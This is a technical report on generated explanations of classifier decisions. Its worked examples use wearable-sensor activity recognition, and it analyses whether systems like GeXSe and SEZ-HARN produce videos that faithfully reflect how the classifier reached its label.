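# Generated Explanations of Classifier Decisions and the Problem of Verifying Their Faithfulness

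## Generated explanations and what it means for one to be faithful

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a few seconds of sensor readings "walking" or "lying down". Most classifiers in current research are neural networks, and inspecting the numbers inside one reveals almost nothing about why it produced a given category. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make such decisions understandable. Some of its methods use a generative model, a network that synthesises images, video or movement, to produce something people can look at, such as a short film of the recognised activity or an altered copy of a photograph. The synthesised object is called the artefact, and an explanation that consists of one is called a generative explanation. However, generative models can make convincing artefacts of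 almost anything, and a convincing artefact may have no connection to the recognition process, the computation by which the classifier turned its input into its output.

### Recognising activities from worn sensors

Suppose an older man lives alone and wears an inertial measurement unit (IMU) on his wrist, a device that records acceleration, rotation and often the magnetic field. Its accelerometer produces three numbers at every reading, for left-right, forward-backward and up-down motion. Each number combines the constant pull of gravity with acceleration from movement (Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-based Health Monitoring*). At fifty readings a second, three seconds of recording make a table of 150 rows and three columns. The classifier takes this table and outputs "ascending stairs". A carer in another town,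 who knows that the man should keep off the stairs, asks why the classifier gave that output.

She has good reason to ask, because activity recognition makes mistakes. *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (Das, Nishimura and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which one system mistook 13% of work activities for relaxing and another mistook 6% of tooth-brushing for sleep. In the paper's own study, about a remote caregiver monitoring an older adult, participants preferred an explanation in plain sentences to a label alone in 84% of the sampled scenarios.

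The most common answer to the carer's question is an attribution map, which scores how much each part of the input mattered to the output. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (Kundu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the three best-known ways to compute one. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple model whose coefficients serve as the scores. SHAP gives each part of the input its average contribution to the output over all combinations of the other parts. Grad-CAM, which needs a convolutional network, weights each feature map in one layer by how strongly the class score responds to it, then adds the weighted maps into a heatmap.

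A heatmap over a photograph highlights something recognizable, such as a dog's ears. Over sensor data, it highlights parts of a grid whose rows are sensor channels and whose columns are moments in time. In *TRACE-TS* (2026), the heatmap for jogging has bright patches at regular intervals along the wrist-acceleration channel, in step with the runner's gait. For bending forward, the three chest channels brighten when their traces begin to diverge. An engineer who knows where each sensor sits can interpret these patterns, but the carer sees only bright patches. According to *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022), people grasp images and text at first sight, whereas a time series may take expert knowledge to read. Kuschel and colleagues raise a problem that would affect the engineer too. A heatmap shows where the important region is, but not why it mattered or whether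 it mattered only in combination with another region. Sometimes the decisive property, such as a frequency, has no single location in time to mark.

Attribution maps are still more helpful than no explanation. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports a user study in which participants found a LIME explanation helpful for understanding the prediction in 86 of 200 cases and a SHAP explanation in 82 of 200. With no explanation, they reported understanding the prediction in 7 of 200. Even by the participants' own reports, the maps helped in fewer than half of the cases.

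### Explanations drawn from a distribution

Generative explanations are an attempt to give the carer something she can read. Kundu and colleagues define them in terms of probability. Given a sensor sequence $x$ and a predicted activity $y$, the explainer learns a conditional distribution

$$p(e \mid x, y),$$

where $e$ is an artefact that a person can interpret. An explanation is then a draw from this distribution: a video, for example, of the sort that goes with these readings and the label "ascending stairs". The review has two systems to show for the idea. Sun, Salami Pargoo and Ortiz (2023), in *GeXSe (Generative Explanatory Sensor System)*, turn readings from sensors in a home into video, and De Silva, Wickramanayake and colleagues (2025), in *SEZ-HARN*, turn IMU signals into skeleton videos, which show a moving stick figure.

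Kundu and colleagues credit the formulation to *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018), but that paper's method gives the user a different output, an attribution map. The method uses a generative model to fill in regions of a photograph with plausible content, and searches for the regions whose replacement most changes the classifier's decision. The generated images are used only to compute the map.

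The review sorts explanation methods for activity recognition into seven families: generative methods, methods that perturb the input, methods that use gradients, rule-like approximations, graph methods, hybrids, and methods based on concepts, prototypes and counterfactuals. The last family overlaps with the generative one, because a counterfactual image, a photograph altered until the classifier changes its decision, is also synthesised. According to the review, generated explanations fit human understanding more naturally than feature scores do, but they are complex to build and hard to verify against the recognition process.

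The difficulty comes from the definition itself, because the classifier appears in $p(e \mid x, y)$ only through its output $y$. A model can therefore satisfy the definition perfectly and carry no information about how the classifier computed $y$. Elsewhere in the review, though, Kundu and colleagues count GeXSe among the methods with built-in interpretability, and they credit such methods with more faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against this inference. They treat inherent interpretability as a claim that someone must verify before anyone relies on it, and they would hold such models to the same tests as any other.

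### Faithful, plausible, intelligible

Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, which for a classifier means the recognition process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They treat readability as a further quality, and this report uses the corresponding term intelligibility. It means how well people can read an explanation and say what it shows. All three qualities come in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses some of it.

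The stairs example shows that faithfulness, intelligibility and plausibility are separate qualities. Suppose most people in the training recordings held a handrail as they climbed, so the classifier detects stairs only from the tilt of the wrist. A heatmap that marks the tilt in the right channel is faithful, but the carer cannot read it, and an expert who can will think it looks wrong because people climb with their legs. A video of a man drinking tea is intelligible but neither plausible nor faithful. A dense technical chart with a rising line may persuade the carer even if she cannot say what any part of it shows and whoever drew it never consulted the classifier. Such a chart is plausible but neither intelligible nor faithful. A clear video of a man climbing, knees lifting at every step, is more worrying. The carer can read it and it looks right, but it is unfaithful because the movement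 of the legs played no part in the decision. She cannot tell from it that the classifier would output the same label if the man sat down and rested his hand on the arm of a chair.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They add that people cannot detect unfaithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Asking viewers whether a generated video is a good explanation therefore measures its plausibility.

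Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, measured the gap between the two qualities in models that answer questions about images and then explain their answers in words. They took the visual details that an explanation cited, changed each one with an image editor, and asked the question again. A detail passed if the new answer and the new explanation both fitted the change. Across 120 image-question pairs, average scores on a scale of 0 to 1 ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A language model judged the results, and when the researchers used a different one to extract the details and judge the results, Gemini's score dropped to 0.555. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, but even the highest score was about a third short of the maximum. The study tested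 written explanations, and a video gives its viewer far more detail to believe.

### Embeddings, decoders and diffusion models

How much of that detail could come from the classifier depends on how the artefact is made. A neural network processes its input in stages. The output of an intermediate stage is a vector of numbers called an embedding, which represents the input in a form suited to the network's task. In activity recognition, an encoder typically compresses a window of sensor readings into an embedding, and a final stage converts the embedding into one score per activity. A decoder turns an embedding into an artefact, such as the positions of a stick figure's joints in each frame of a video.

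An embedding of a few hundred numbers cannot specify every pixel of a video, and a wrist sensor does not record the colour of a staircase. The decoder fills in the missing details using its generative prior, which is what it has learned from training examples about how images or movements usually look. It needs this prior to produce a video at all, but nothing in the finished video shows which details came from the embedding and which came from the prior.

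Many current generators are diffusion models, which make images by learning to remove noise. Training starts from a real image $e_0$ and adds a little random noise at each of $T$ steps, until almost nothing but noise remains. Sun and colleagues give the usual rule, in which each noisier version $e_t$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,e_{t-1}$ and variance $\beta_t$, a small number that sets how much noise the step adds. A network then learns to reverse a single step by estimating the slightly cleaner $e_{t-1}$ from $e_t$. To generate a new image, the program starts with fresh random noise and applies the network $T$ times, which gradually produces a clean image. The network can also be given a condition, such as a caption or an embedding, at every pass, which pulls the result towards images that went with similar conditions in training. The same condition with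 different starting noise gives a different image. Any detail that changes between these images, such as the handrail or the man's shoes, comes from the random noise and the prior, so it cannot be information about the classifier.

### Four ties between artefact and classifier

Generated explanations differ most in the classifier's role in producing them. There are four basic arrangements, and a system can combine them.

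In a *label tie*, the generator receives only the input and the classifier's label, which is the literal reading of $p(e \mid x, y)$. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the equivalent in text, where a separate component learns from examples of human explanations to justify the model's decision, and they find no guarantee that its justifications are faithful. With a label tie, the artefact can show what the label means. If the generator actually uses the readings, the artefact can also show what movement fits them, which may help a carer notice an error. It cannot distinguish between two classifiers that give the same label for different reasons. If the label is wrong, the generator may well produce a high-quality video of an event that did not happen.

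In an *embedding tie*, a decoder produces the artefact from the classifier's own embedding, the same vector from which the classifier computes its scores. Two inputs with the same embedding give the same artefact, apart from random noise, so any other difference between artefacts must correspond to a difference that the classifier has retained. But the classifier may not use everything it retains. Suppose the embedding $z$ has 512 numbers, the classifier distinguishes 12 activities, and its last stage computes the scores as $Wz$, where $W$ is a matrix with 12 rows. Then $z$ can change in at least $512 - 12 = 500$ independent directions without affecting any score, and the decoder can draw on all of them. A stick figure might lift its knees because of information in the embedding that plays no part in the decision. A decoder may also ignore everything in the embedding except which activity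 it indicates, and generate the same typical climb every time, in which case the embedding tie is no more than a label tie.

In a *score tie*, the classifier's scores steer the generation. A diffusion model allows this at every step. Sun and colleagues give the standard formula, which in the notation used above reads

$$\nabla_{e_t} \log p(e_t \mid y) = \nabla_{e_t} \log p(e_t) + s\,\nabla_{e_t} \log p(y \mid e_t).$$

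The first term on the right moves the noisy image towards images in general, the last moves it towards images that the classifier would assign to category $y$, and the number $s$ sets the strength of the last term. Most methods for counterfactual images rely on some form of score tie. An advantage of the score tie is that anyone can check the result by feeding the finished artefact to the classifier and seeing whether the score moved. If it did, the alteration was sufficient to change the decision. This check tests the classifier's behaviour but reveals little about the internal process behind it, and if the artefact differs from the original in several respects, the check doesn't show which of them mattered. The prior also keeps the search among realistic images, so the method may never expose a faint, unnatural pattern that the classifier responds to.

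Sensor data adds another obstacle, because a classifier that takes accelerations as input cannot score a video. The generator must either produce synthetic accelerations, which the carer cannot read, or be steered by a second classifier that takes images, in which case the artefact reflects the second classifier. Image classifiers can have a similar problem, because the steering term needs a network that can handle half-noisy images, and that network may not be the one the user asked about.

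In a *decision tie*, the classifier makes the artefact first and then decides from the artefact alone. The nearest established design is the concept bottleneck model, which Kuschel and colleagues describe. The network predicts a set of concepts that people can name, and computes its output only from those. They note that this requires extra labels for training and often reduces accuracy, since all the information has to pass through the bottleneck. For activity recognition, a decision tie could mean turning the accelerations into a moving skeleton and classifying the skeleton. Provided no side channel carries information around the skeleton, the label depends only on the skeleton, and one can edit it to see whether the label changes. This is a stronger guarantee than any of the other ties can give, but it covers only the last stage. Even in that stage, the network may respond to a jitter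 in one joint too small for a person to see. The step from accelerations to skeleton remains as opaque as before, and the recognition may happen there. For example, if the first network responds to a tilted wrist by generating a textbook climb, the label follows faithfully from the climb, but the carer cannot tell that the climb was generated because of the wrist.

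## Turning sensor readings into video: GeXSe

Sun and colleagues first posted the GeXSe paper in 2023 and later revised it. The system would give the carer a label and a short video. One encoder processes the sensor readings and passes its features to two separate branches of the network, called heads. One head outputs the activity label, and the other outputs an embedding from which a diffusion model makes the video. In terms of the four ties, this arrangement is weaker than an embedding tie, because the classifier doesn't compute its label from the embedding that the decoder receives.

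### One window through the encoder

Sun and colleagues trained and tested the encoder on three public datasets. In UCI-HAR, 30 people wore a smartphone at the waist while they walked, used stairs, sat, stood or lay down. In PAMAP2, nine people wore IMUs on the hand, chest and ankle, and the dataset also includes heart rate and temperature. Opportunity covers actions such as opening a fridge or drawer, recorded in 77 channels. A window from UCI-HAR is a table of 128 rows and nine columns, covering 2.56 seconds at 50 readings a second.

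The encoder begins with a fast Fourier convolution, a layer that re-expresses each column as a sum of regular oscillations. For a column of readings $x_0, \dots, x_{127}$, the Fourier transform computes

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{127} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/128},$$

where the complex number $X_k$ gives the strength and timing of the oscillation that completes $k$ cycles in the window. A man who takes about two steps a second produces a large value near $k = 5$, since five cycles in 2.56 seconds is 1.95 a second. The layer stacks the real and imaginary parts as separate channels and slides a small set of learned weights along the frequencies. It then normalises the result, sets negative values to zero and transforms everything back into time. Every $X_k$ depends on all 128 readings, so even a narrow filter responds to the rhythm of the whole window. An ordinary convolution over time would cover only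 a short stretch of it.

Two larger blocks follow, each with four parallel branches. Three of the branches combine fully connected layers with another Fourier convolution, and the fourth has only fully connected layers. Each branch supplies a quarter of the block's output. A pooling layer then averages each feature map into a single number, giving a vector of pooled features, $h$.

Both heads take $h$ as input. The label head, built from fully connected layers and a further Fourier convolution, computes a probability for each activity. The embedding head is a single layer that computes the embedding $z$. In their detailed account of the architecture, Sun and colleagues place the two heads side by side after the pooling layer. The caption to their overview diagram could suggest instead that the label comes from $z$, because it describes a classification module that interprets the embedded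 signals.

### Matching a language model's embedding

The embedding $z$ has to be something that a video generator can use. Sun and colleagues take their target from XLNet, a pretrained language model. XLNet converts the written description of an activity, such as "walking upstairs", into a vector $t$ with $N$ numbers, and training moves $z$ towards that vector by reducing the mean squared error

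$$L_{\text{repr}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(t_i - z_i)^2.$$

The label head has the usual classification loss, $L_{\text{class}} = -\log p_{\text{true}}$, where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the head gives to the correct activity. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two,

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{repr}} + \beta L_{\text{class}},$$

in which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of each task. Both terms compare an output with the annotation. Neither compares the two outputs with each other, so the heads learn to agree only in so far as each learns to be right.

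The choice of target also limits what $z$ can carry. Suppose the annotators described every climb as "walking upstairs". Then every climb has the same target, whether the man gripped a handrail or took two steps at a time, and training penalises any difference between climbs that survives in $z$. When the readings leave the activity uncertain, squared error is lowest at the average of the targets, weighted by probability:

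$$z^* = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\, t_a.$$

Here $a$ runs over the activities and $t_a$ is the embedding of activity $a$'s description. A perfectly trained $z$ would therefore contain nothing about the window except how probable each activity was. In a real network, traces of the individual movement will remain, but the better the training works, the closer GeXSe comes to a label tie.

Sun and colleagues want $z$ to drop some distinctions that the label makes. Opportunity treats "open door 1" and "open door 2" as separate activities. The label head has to tell them apart, while the embedding head should give them a shared representation. This is sensible if the aim is to show someone opening a door, since the decoder doesn't need to distinguish between the doors. It also means that the video cannot show that the classifier chose door 2, or why.

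### Where the picture comes from

Sun and colleagues trained the decoder separately from the encoder, on varied activity videos, each paired with a language embedding. The decoder learned to generate video that fits such an embedding. When GeXSe runs, $z$ takes the place of the language embedding. The steering formula they quote does not tie the video to the classifier's score, because the sensor classifier cannot score video. The example outputs have 24 frames, at a stated rate of 24 frames a second.

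This design saves a lot of work because nobody has to film people while recording their sensors, and a home with different sensors needs a new encoder but not a new video generator. However, the decoder never learns how sensor readings relate to movements. Even if $z$ retains a trace of the man's tilted wrist, nothing in the decoder's training connects that trace with a wrist in the video.

In Sun and colleagues' example, the sensors register someone closing a dishwasher, the encoder produces an embedding for that activity, and the decoder generates a short scene. The readings do not describe the dishwasher's door or the kitchen around it, so the room, the furniture and the body in the scene come from the decoder's training videos.

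The decoder's video can also fail to match its embedding. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion process occasionally gives unstable or inaccurate output, with frames that do not precisely represent the input description, but they don't report how often. They also note that the 500 diffusion steps make GeXSe slow for real-time use, that most of the available data comes from indoor settings, and that GeXSe recognises only one activity at a time, from a restricted set. A man who climbs the stairs while talking on the phone therefore gets one label and one scene, even if the classifier responded to the arm holding the phone.

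### What the heart and the red bar measure

If an embedding captures little more than the activity, a brisk climb and a laboured one would produce much the same video. To show such differences, Sun and colleagues add visual cues by fixed rules, without retraining the decoder. Each sensor channel $i$ has an activation level $a_i$ between 0 and 1, and a rule $f$ maps this level to a change in the video, $V_i = f(a_i)$. A higher accelerometer level raises the video's frame rate. A heart in the top right corner pulses according to the heart-rate level, and a red bar in the bottom left shows temperature. The PAMAP2 videos have all three cues, while the UCI-HAR and Opportunity videos have only the frame rate.

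The cues are the only part of the video that might show the carer which readings mattered, so it matters what $a_i$ measures. Sun and colleagues describe it in two incompatible ways. In their account of the method, the levels are sensor contributions derived from activations in the encoder. In the survey that tested the cues, the levels follow the input. Sun and colleagues asked viewers whether changes in acceleration, heart rate and temperature were visible, on the premise that more acceleration should give a higher frame rate.

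The difference matters when a low sensor reading is decisive. Suppose the man is asleep, his heart is beating 50 times a minute, and the classifier outputs "lying" largely because of that slow pulse. If $a_i$ measures the reading, the heart on the screen beats slowly, which is accurate but would look the same with any other classifier, or with none. If $a_i$ measures the reading's contribution to the output, the heart on the screen beats fast because the contribution was large. The carer would mistake this for a racing pulse and might call an ambulance.

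Sun, Salami Pargoo and colleagues (2024), in *VCHAR*, a follow-up by the same group, lean towards the contribution reading. They present one example video as showing that a sensor on the left foot was crucial to detecting the activity. But for GeXSe, Sun and colleagues define only the range of $a_i$ and give no formula for computing it from the encoder. Such a formula would need some care, because an ordinary convolution mixes its input channels, so after the first layer there may be no activation that belongs to the heart-rate sensor alone. A large activation can also have no effect on the label if later layers discard it. To establish contribution, one would have to change the heart-rate readings and see whether the label's probability changed.

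On the evidence in the paper, the carer should read the cues as a coarse display of the measurements. PAMAP2 has accelerometers on the hand, chest and ankle, but the video's single playback speed cannot show which limb moved. The video has no cue for the gyroscope or magnetometer readings.

### Recognition scores and hidden errors

Sun and colleagues evaluate the encoder by its F1 score. For each activity, precision is the share of windows with that label that really show the activity, and recall is the share of the activity's windows that get the label. F1 combines the two as

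$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

and the overall score averages it over all activities. The test data came from people who did not appear in the training data. GeXSe scored 0.89 on PAMAP2, 0.96 on UCI-HAR and 0.83 on Opportunity.

GeXSe clearly outperforms existing classifiers only on Opportunity, where the next best, a Fourier-based network called UniTS, scored 0.78. UniTS equalled GeXSe on PAMAP2. On UCI-HAR, GeXSe scored 0.96 with about 6.4 million parameters, while a convolutional network scored 0.95 with about 310,000. Sun and colleagues did not compare GeXSe with a version without the embedding head, so it is unclear from the scores whether learning to match descriptions helped or hurt recognition.

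The scores also do not measure the quality of the explanations. They come from the label head alone, so they would be the same even if the decoder produced an identical video for every window. Sun and colleagues report no corresponding score for the embedding, such as how often the description nearest to $z$ is the correct one. They assess the videos by surveying viewers.

The classifier's errors help show where a video might mislead. On Opportunity, F1 was 0.99 for drinking from a cup but only 0.53 for closing drawer 1 and 0.64 for closing drawer 2. If the embedding merges drawers as it is supposed to merge doors, the video will show someone closing a drawer whether or not the classifier picked the right one, so it would look correct even when the classifier made its most common kind of mistake.

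On UCI-HAR, the label head mislabeled 4% of the "walking upstairs" windows. Sun and colleagues note that it had difficulty separating this activity from walking, and they take this as a sign that the two lie close together in the latent embedding space. That inference should be treated with caution because the errors come from the label head, whereas the decoder uses the embedding head's output, and a confusion in one may not occur in the other.

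### A label and a video that disagree

Suppose the label head gives a window a probability of 0.55 for "walking upstairs" and 0.45 for "walking", and no other activity is in contention. The label is "walking upstairs". Let $t_u$ and $t_w$ be XLNet's embeddings of the two descriptions, and suppose the embedding head outputs

$$z = 0.4\,t_u + 0.6\,t_w.$$

This point is 40% of the way from "walking" to "walking upstairs", so it is closer to "walking". The decoder will probably generate a man walking across a level floor, although it may produce something odd, because it was trained on the embeddings of actual descriptions and not on points between them. If it does generate level walking, the carer will see that video above the label "walking upstairs".

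The video is no more authoritative than the label, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the classifier made a mistake. Three causes can look the same on her screen: the classifier may have treated the movement as similar to level walking, the embedding head alone may have caused the mismatch, or the embedding may be right and the diffusion process may have produced inaccurate frames.

With only two activities, perfectly trained heads would agree. The ideal embedding for this window would be $0.55\,t_u + 0.45\,t_w$, which is closer to "walking upstairs", matching the label. The real heads disagree here because they are imperfect in different ways. One is a single layer and the other is more complex, they minimise different losses, and both were applied to a man whose gait was absent from the training data.

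With three activities, even perfect training is no safeguard. Imagine that the correct probabilities are 0.4 for standing, 0.3 for walking and 0.3 for walking upstairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, place the embeddings of the three descriptions on a line, with "standing" at 0, "walking" at 10 and "walking upstairs" at 11. The last two are close together because the phrases are so similar. The ideal embedding is then

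$$0.4 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 11 = 6.3,$$

which is 3.7 from "walking" and 6.3 from "standing". The correct label for the classifier to output is "standing", yet the embedding points to a video of someone walking. The distances between XLNet's embeddings decide this outcome, and those distances depend on language. They play no part in the label head's choice between its probabilities.

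A match between the label and the video is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears, because the two can rest on different features of the sensor data. The label head might detect stairs from the tilt of the phone while the embedding head detects them from the rhythm of the steps. Counting how often the heads disagree would miss such cases but would at least measure the visible mismatches. Sun and colleagues report no such count.

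### Is GeXSe intrinsically interpretable?

Kundu and colleagues call a model intrinsically explainable if its own architecture generates predictions and explanations jointly. A post-hoc method applies an external module to a trained model after it has made a prediction. GeXSe meets part of the intrinsic definition, since a single pass through the encoder gives both the label and the embedding, and Sun and colleagues trained the two heads together. But a separately trained decoder then generates the video.

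Deleting the decoder and the embedding head from the trained GeXSe system would leave every label unchanged, so the video is a by-product of recognition. X-CHAR, another system that Kundu and colleagues count as intrinsic, is a concept bottleneck model whose concepts are sub-activities, such as opening a fridge or pouring water. It needs these concepts to produce a label, so its explanation is a stage of the recognition process. The review's general claim that intrinsic methods give more faithful explanations therefore has some basis for X-CHAR, but it does not carry over to GeXSe.

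The best counterargument is that both heads share an encoder, so any distinction missing from $h$ is missing from both the label and the video. The representation loss also shapes $h$ during training, so the label head uses features that partly reflect the descriptions. If the video shows level walking under the label "walking upstairs", $h$ may barely separate the two activities, which would make the label unreliable too. The mismatch would then give the carer a useful warning that the label alone could not.

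This argument is reasonable, and it could be tested by checking whether embeddings that fall near the wrong description predict wrong labels. Without that test, the shared encoder suggests that the video and the label are probably connected, but the strength of the connection is unknown. Even if it is strong, the carer could learn from the video only that the classifier had trouble telling two activities apart, not whether the wrist, the rhythm or the heart rate decided the label.

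In VCHAR, Sun and colleagues changed the decoder's input to the encoder's predictions, which are a label for a complex activity, such as cleaning up, and probabilities for smaller ones, such as opening the dishwasher. A language model organises these predictions for the video generator. This design makes the video less likely to contradict the label, and the smaller activities give the carer more to check. But it is also closer to a label tie, and the language model could introduce its own errors.

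When Sun and colleagues evaluate GeXSe's videos, they claim less for them than the review does. They distinguish interpreting a model from representing data in another medium, and they hold that the usual techniques for assessing interpretability do not apply to their multimodal method. Elsewhere, however, they call the videos explanations. The system's structure fits the more modest description, because GeXSe translates a recognised activity into a picture of that activity and then adds some of the measurements.

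## Turning motion-sensor signals into skeleton videos: SEZ-HARN

SEZ-HARN, which De Silva and colleagues built for worn motion sensors, computes a single embedding from the sensor readings. It chooses the label by comparing that embedding with a set of reference vectors, and a decoder turns the same embedding into a skeleton video. GeXSe, by contrast, makes its video from an embedding that its label head never uses. SEZ-HARN also attempts a harder recognition task than GeXSe does, because it has to name activities for which it had no sensor recordings in training.

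### Recognising activities absent from training

An ordinary classifier can output only the activities in its training data. Labelled sensor recordings take time and money to collect, and the four datasets that De Silva and colleagues used cover between 12 and 27 activities each. If nobody climbed stairs in the training recordings, the classifier could not output "ascending stairs" for the man on his staircase and would output another activity, probably "walking".

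Zero-shot recognition avoids this limit by giving every activity a description that does not come from the sensors. During training, the network learns to map sensor readings to the descriptions of the activities it has recordings for, called the seen classes. To recognise an unseen class, the program needs only that class's description. It maps the new readings in the same way and picks the description that matches best.

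Early systems used lists of attributes written by experts, and later ones used embeddings of activity names. Names contain little information about movement, so *TEZARNet* (Deelaka, De Silva and colleagues, 2023) used videos of the activities instead. SEZ-HARN builds on that model, which could not explain its decisions.

For three of the datasets, PAMAP2, DaLiAc and MHEALTH, De Silva and colleagues collected ten videos per activity from YouTube and other public sources. Each video shows one person performing the whole action, with little of the body hidden. I3D, a pretrained video network, converts each video into a vector, and the average of an activity's vectors is its class vector, $v_c$. The fourth dataset, UTD-MHAD, came with its own videos. The choice of videos also affects the explanations, because the decoder learns movement from the same collection. The clips chosen for "playing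 soccer" show a goalkeeper jumping sideways.

### From readings to label

SEZ-HARN's encoder is a bidirectional long short-term memory network (Bi-LSTM). An LSTM processes a sequence one reading at a time and updates a running memory at each step. The bidirectional version processes the sequence both forwards and backwards, so its representation of each moment can reflect the readings before and after it. A final layer converts the result into an embedding $f$ with as many numbers as a class vector.

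To choose a label, SEZ-HARN measures how far $f$ extends in the direction of each class vector,

$$\beta_k = f \cdot \frac{v_k}{\lVert v_k\rVert_2},$$

and converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P(y_k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\beta_k)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta_j)}.$$

In an example with vectors of only two numbers, suppose the class vector for walking is $(3, 4)$ and the one for lying is $(5, 0)$, both of length 5, and the readings give $f = (3, 3)$. The score for walking is $(3\times3 + 3\times4)/5 = 4.2$ and the score for lying is $(3\times5)/5 = 3$. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23, so the label is "walking".

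Doubling the length of $f$ would double both scores and raise the probability of walking to 0.92, but the label would stay the same. The label depends only on the direction of $f$, while the decoder also receives its length. SEZ-HARN's skeleton could therefore change because of something that doesn't affect the label, which is the general weakness of an embedding tie.

### Three losses

Training minimises three losses together. The first pulls the embedding towards the class vector of the correct activity $y$:

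$$L_M = \lVert f - v_y \rVert_2.$$

The second is the usual classification loss, $L_C = -\log P(y \mid x)$, computed over the seen classes.

The third trains the decoder. For each activity, the program picks a random video from the collection, and a pose-estimation model called BlazePose finds the positions of the person's joints. De Silva and colleagues keep 12 of its 25 points. The resulting movement, $h$, is the decoder's target. The decoder, which they took from an existing skeleton model pretrained on other motion data, tries to reproduce $h$ once from the sensor embedding $f$ and once from the class vector $v_y$. If $\bar h_f$ and $\bar h_v$ are its two attempts, the loss is

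$$L_R = \lVert \bar h_f - h \rVert_2 + \lVert \bar h_v - h \rVert_2.$$

The total is a weighted sum,

$$L = L_M + \lambda L_C + \alpha L_R,$$

with $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. These weights do not directly show how much each loss matters, since the losses are on different scales.

After training, the matching includes the class vectors of unseen activities, and the decoder generates a skeleton video from $f$ alone. As in GeXSe, deleting the decoder at this stage would not change any label. Unlike GeXSe's decoder, SEZ-HARN's works from the vector that determined the label.

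### Accuracy on unseen activities

De Silva and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each unseen activity and averaged the results. Ghosh (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap in Zero-Shot HAR*, shows why this is better than computing one accuracy over all windows. In Ghosh's PAMAP2 test data, 51% of the windows came from someone folding laundry, so a model that always output "folding laundry" would be right about half the time, but its accuracy averaged over the four unseen activities would be 25%.

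The table gives the average accuracy per class, in percent, for SEZ-HARN and its predecessor.

| Dataset | SEZ-HARN | TEZARNet |
|---|---|---|
| PAMAP2 | 55.20 | 58.27 |
| DaLiAc | 76.41 | 76.10 |
| MHEALTH | 46.67 | 40.40 |
| UTD-MHAD | 32.52 | 32.60 |

SEZ-HARN scores about three points lower than TEZARNet on PAMAP2, about six points higher on MHEALTH, and about the same on the other two datasets. De Silva and colleagues claim on their project page that SEZ-HARN outperforms black-box zero-shot models, but of these results only the one on MHEALTH clearly supports that. In the paper's abstract, they claim only competitive accuracy.

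The SEZ-HARN paper also concludes that adding explanations did not compromise performance. Its comparison with TEZARNet cannot isolate that effect, because the two models use different rules for choosing among unseen classes. Isolating it would require comparing SEZ-HARN with a version trained at $\alpha = 0$, which would have the same encoder and matching rule but no training from the decoder.

The paper gives no chance level for these accuracies. On MHEALTH, each test held out three activities. If the classifier had only those three to choose from, guessing would score 33.3%, so 46.67% would be a modest improvement. The labels being explained will often be wrong.

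Ghosh's best model, which uses written descriptions of the activities, reached 63.5% on the four unseen PAMAP2 activities. Ghosh used a different split of the activities, a single training run and only 194 test windows, so this result does not establish that written descriptions work better than videos.

### What the decoder can learn

The skeleton video looks like a reconstruction of the wearer's movement, but the training target makes that very hard to achieve. When the readings come from a man walking with a slight limp, the target is the movement of a stranger walking in a randomly chosen video. Once the activity is fixed, the choice of video has nothing to do with the readings. The distribution of possible targets for a given embedding is therefore

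$$p(h \mid f) = \sum_c P(c \mid f)\, p(h \mid c),$$

where $P(c \mid f)$ is the probability that a training window with embedding $f$ belongs to activity $c$. The limp could affect this distribution only by changing the probabilities of the activities. It cannot change $p(h \mid c)$, the distribution of movements in the videos of an activity.

If training used squared error, the decoder's best output would be an average weighted by probability, like GeXSe's ideal embedding:

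$$h^*(f) = \sum_c P(c \mid f)\, m_c,$$

where $m_c$ is the average movement in the videos of activity $c$. For example, suppose that walking and climbing stairs are both seen classes, that the knee rises 20 cm in the average walking video and 35 cm in the average stairs video, and that the embedding gives probabilities of 0.8 for walking and 0.2 for stairs. The best output is then a knee lift of

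$$0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 35 = 23\ \text{cm}.$$

The man's own knee might have risen 15 cm or 40 cm, because anyone whose readings led to the same probabilities would get the same 23 cm.

The loss in the paper uses unsquared distances, which changes the best output to the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the possible targets. For a single number, this is the ordinary median. If every walking video had a knee lift of exactly 20 cm and every stairs video 35 cm, the best output in the example would be 20 cm, with an average error of $0.2 \times 15 = 3$ cm. An output of 23 cm would have an average error of 4.8 cm. The skeleton would show plain walking until stairs became the more probable activity, so a viewer would see no sign of the 20% chance of stairs.

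Real targets contain 12 joints over many frames, and the videos of one activity differ, so the change from one movement to another may be less abrupt. But whatever distance the loss uses, the best output depends on the readings only through the probabilities of the seen activities. The other half of $L_R$ has a similar effect, since it trains the decoder to produce a typical movement for the activity when given the class vector, and $L_M$ moves the sensor embedding towards that vector.

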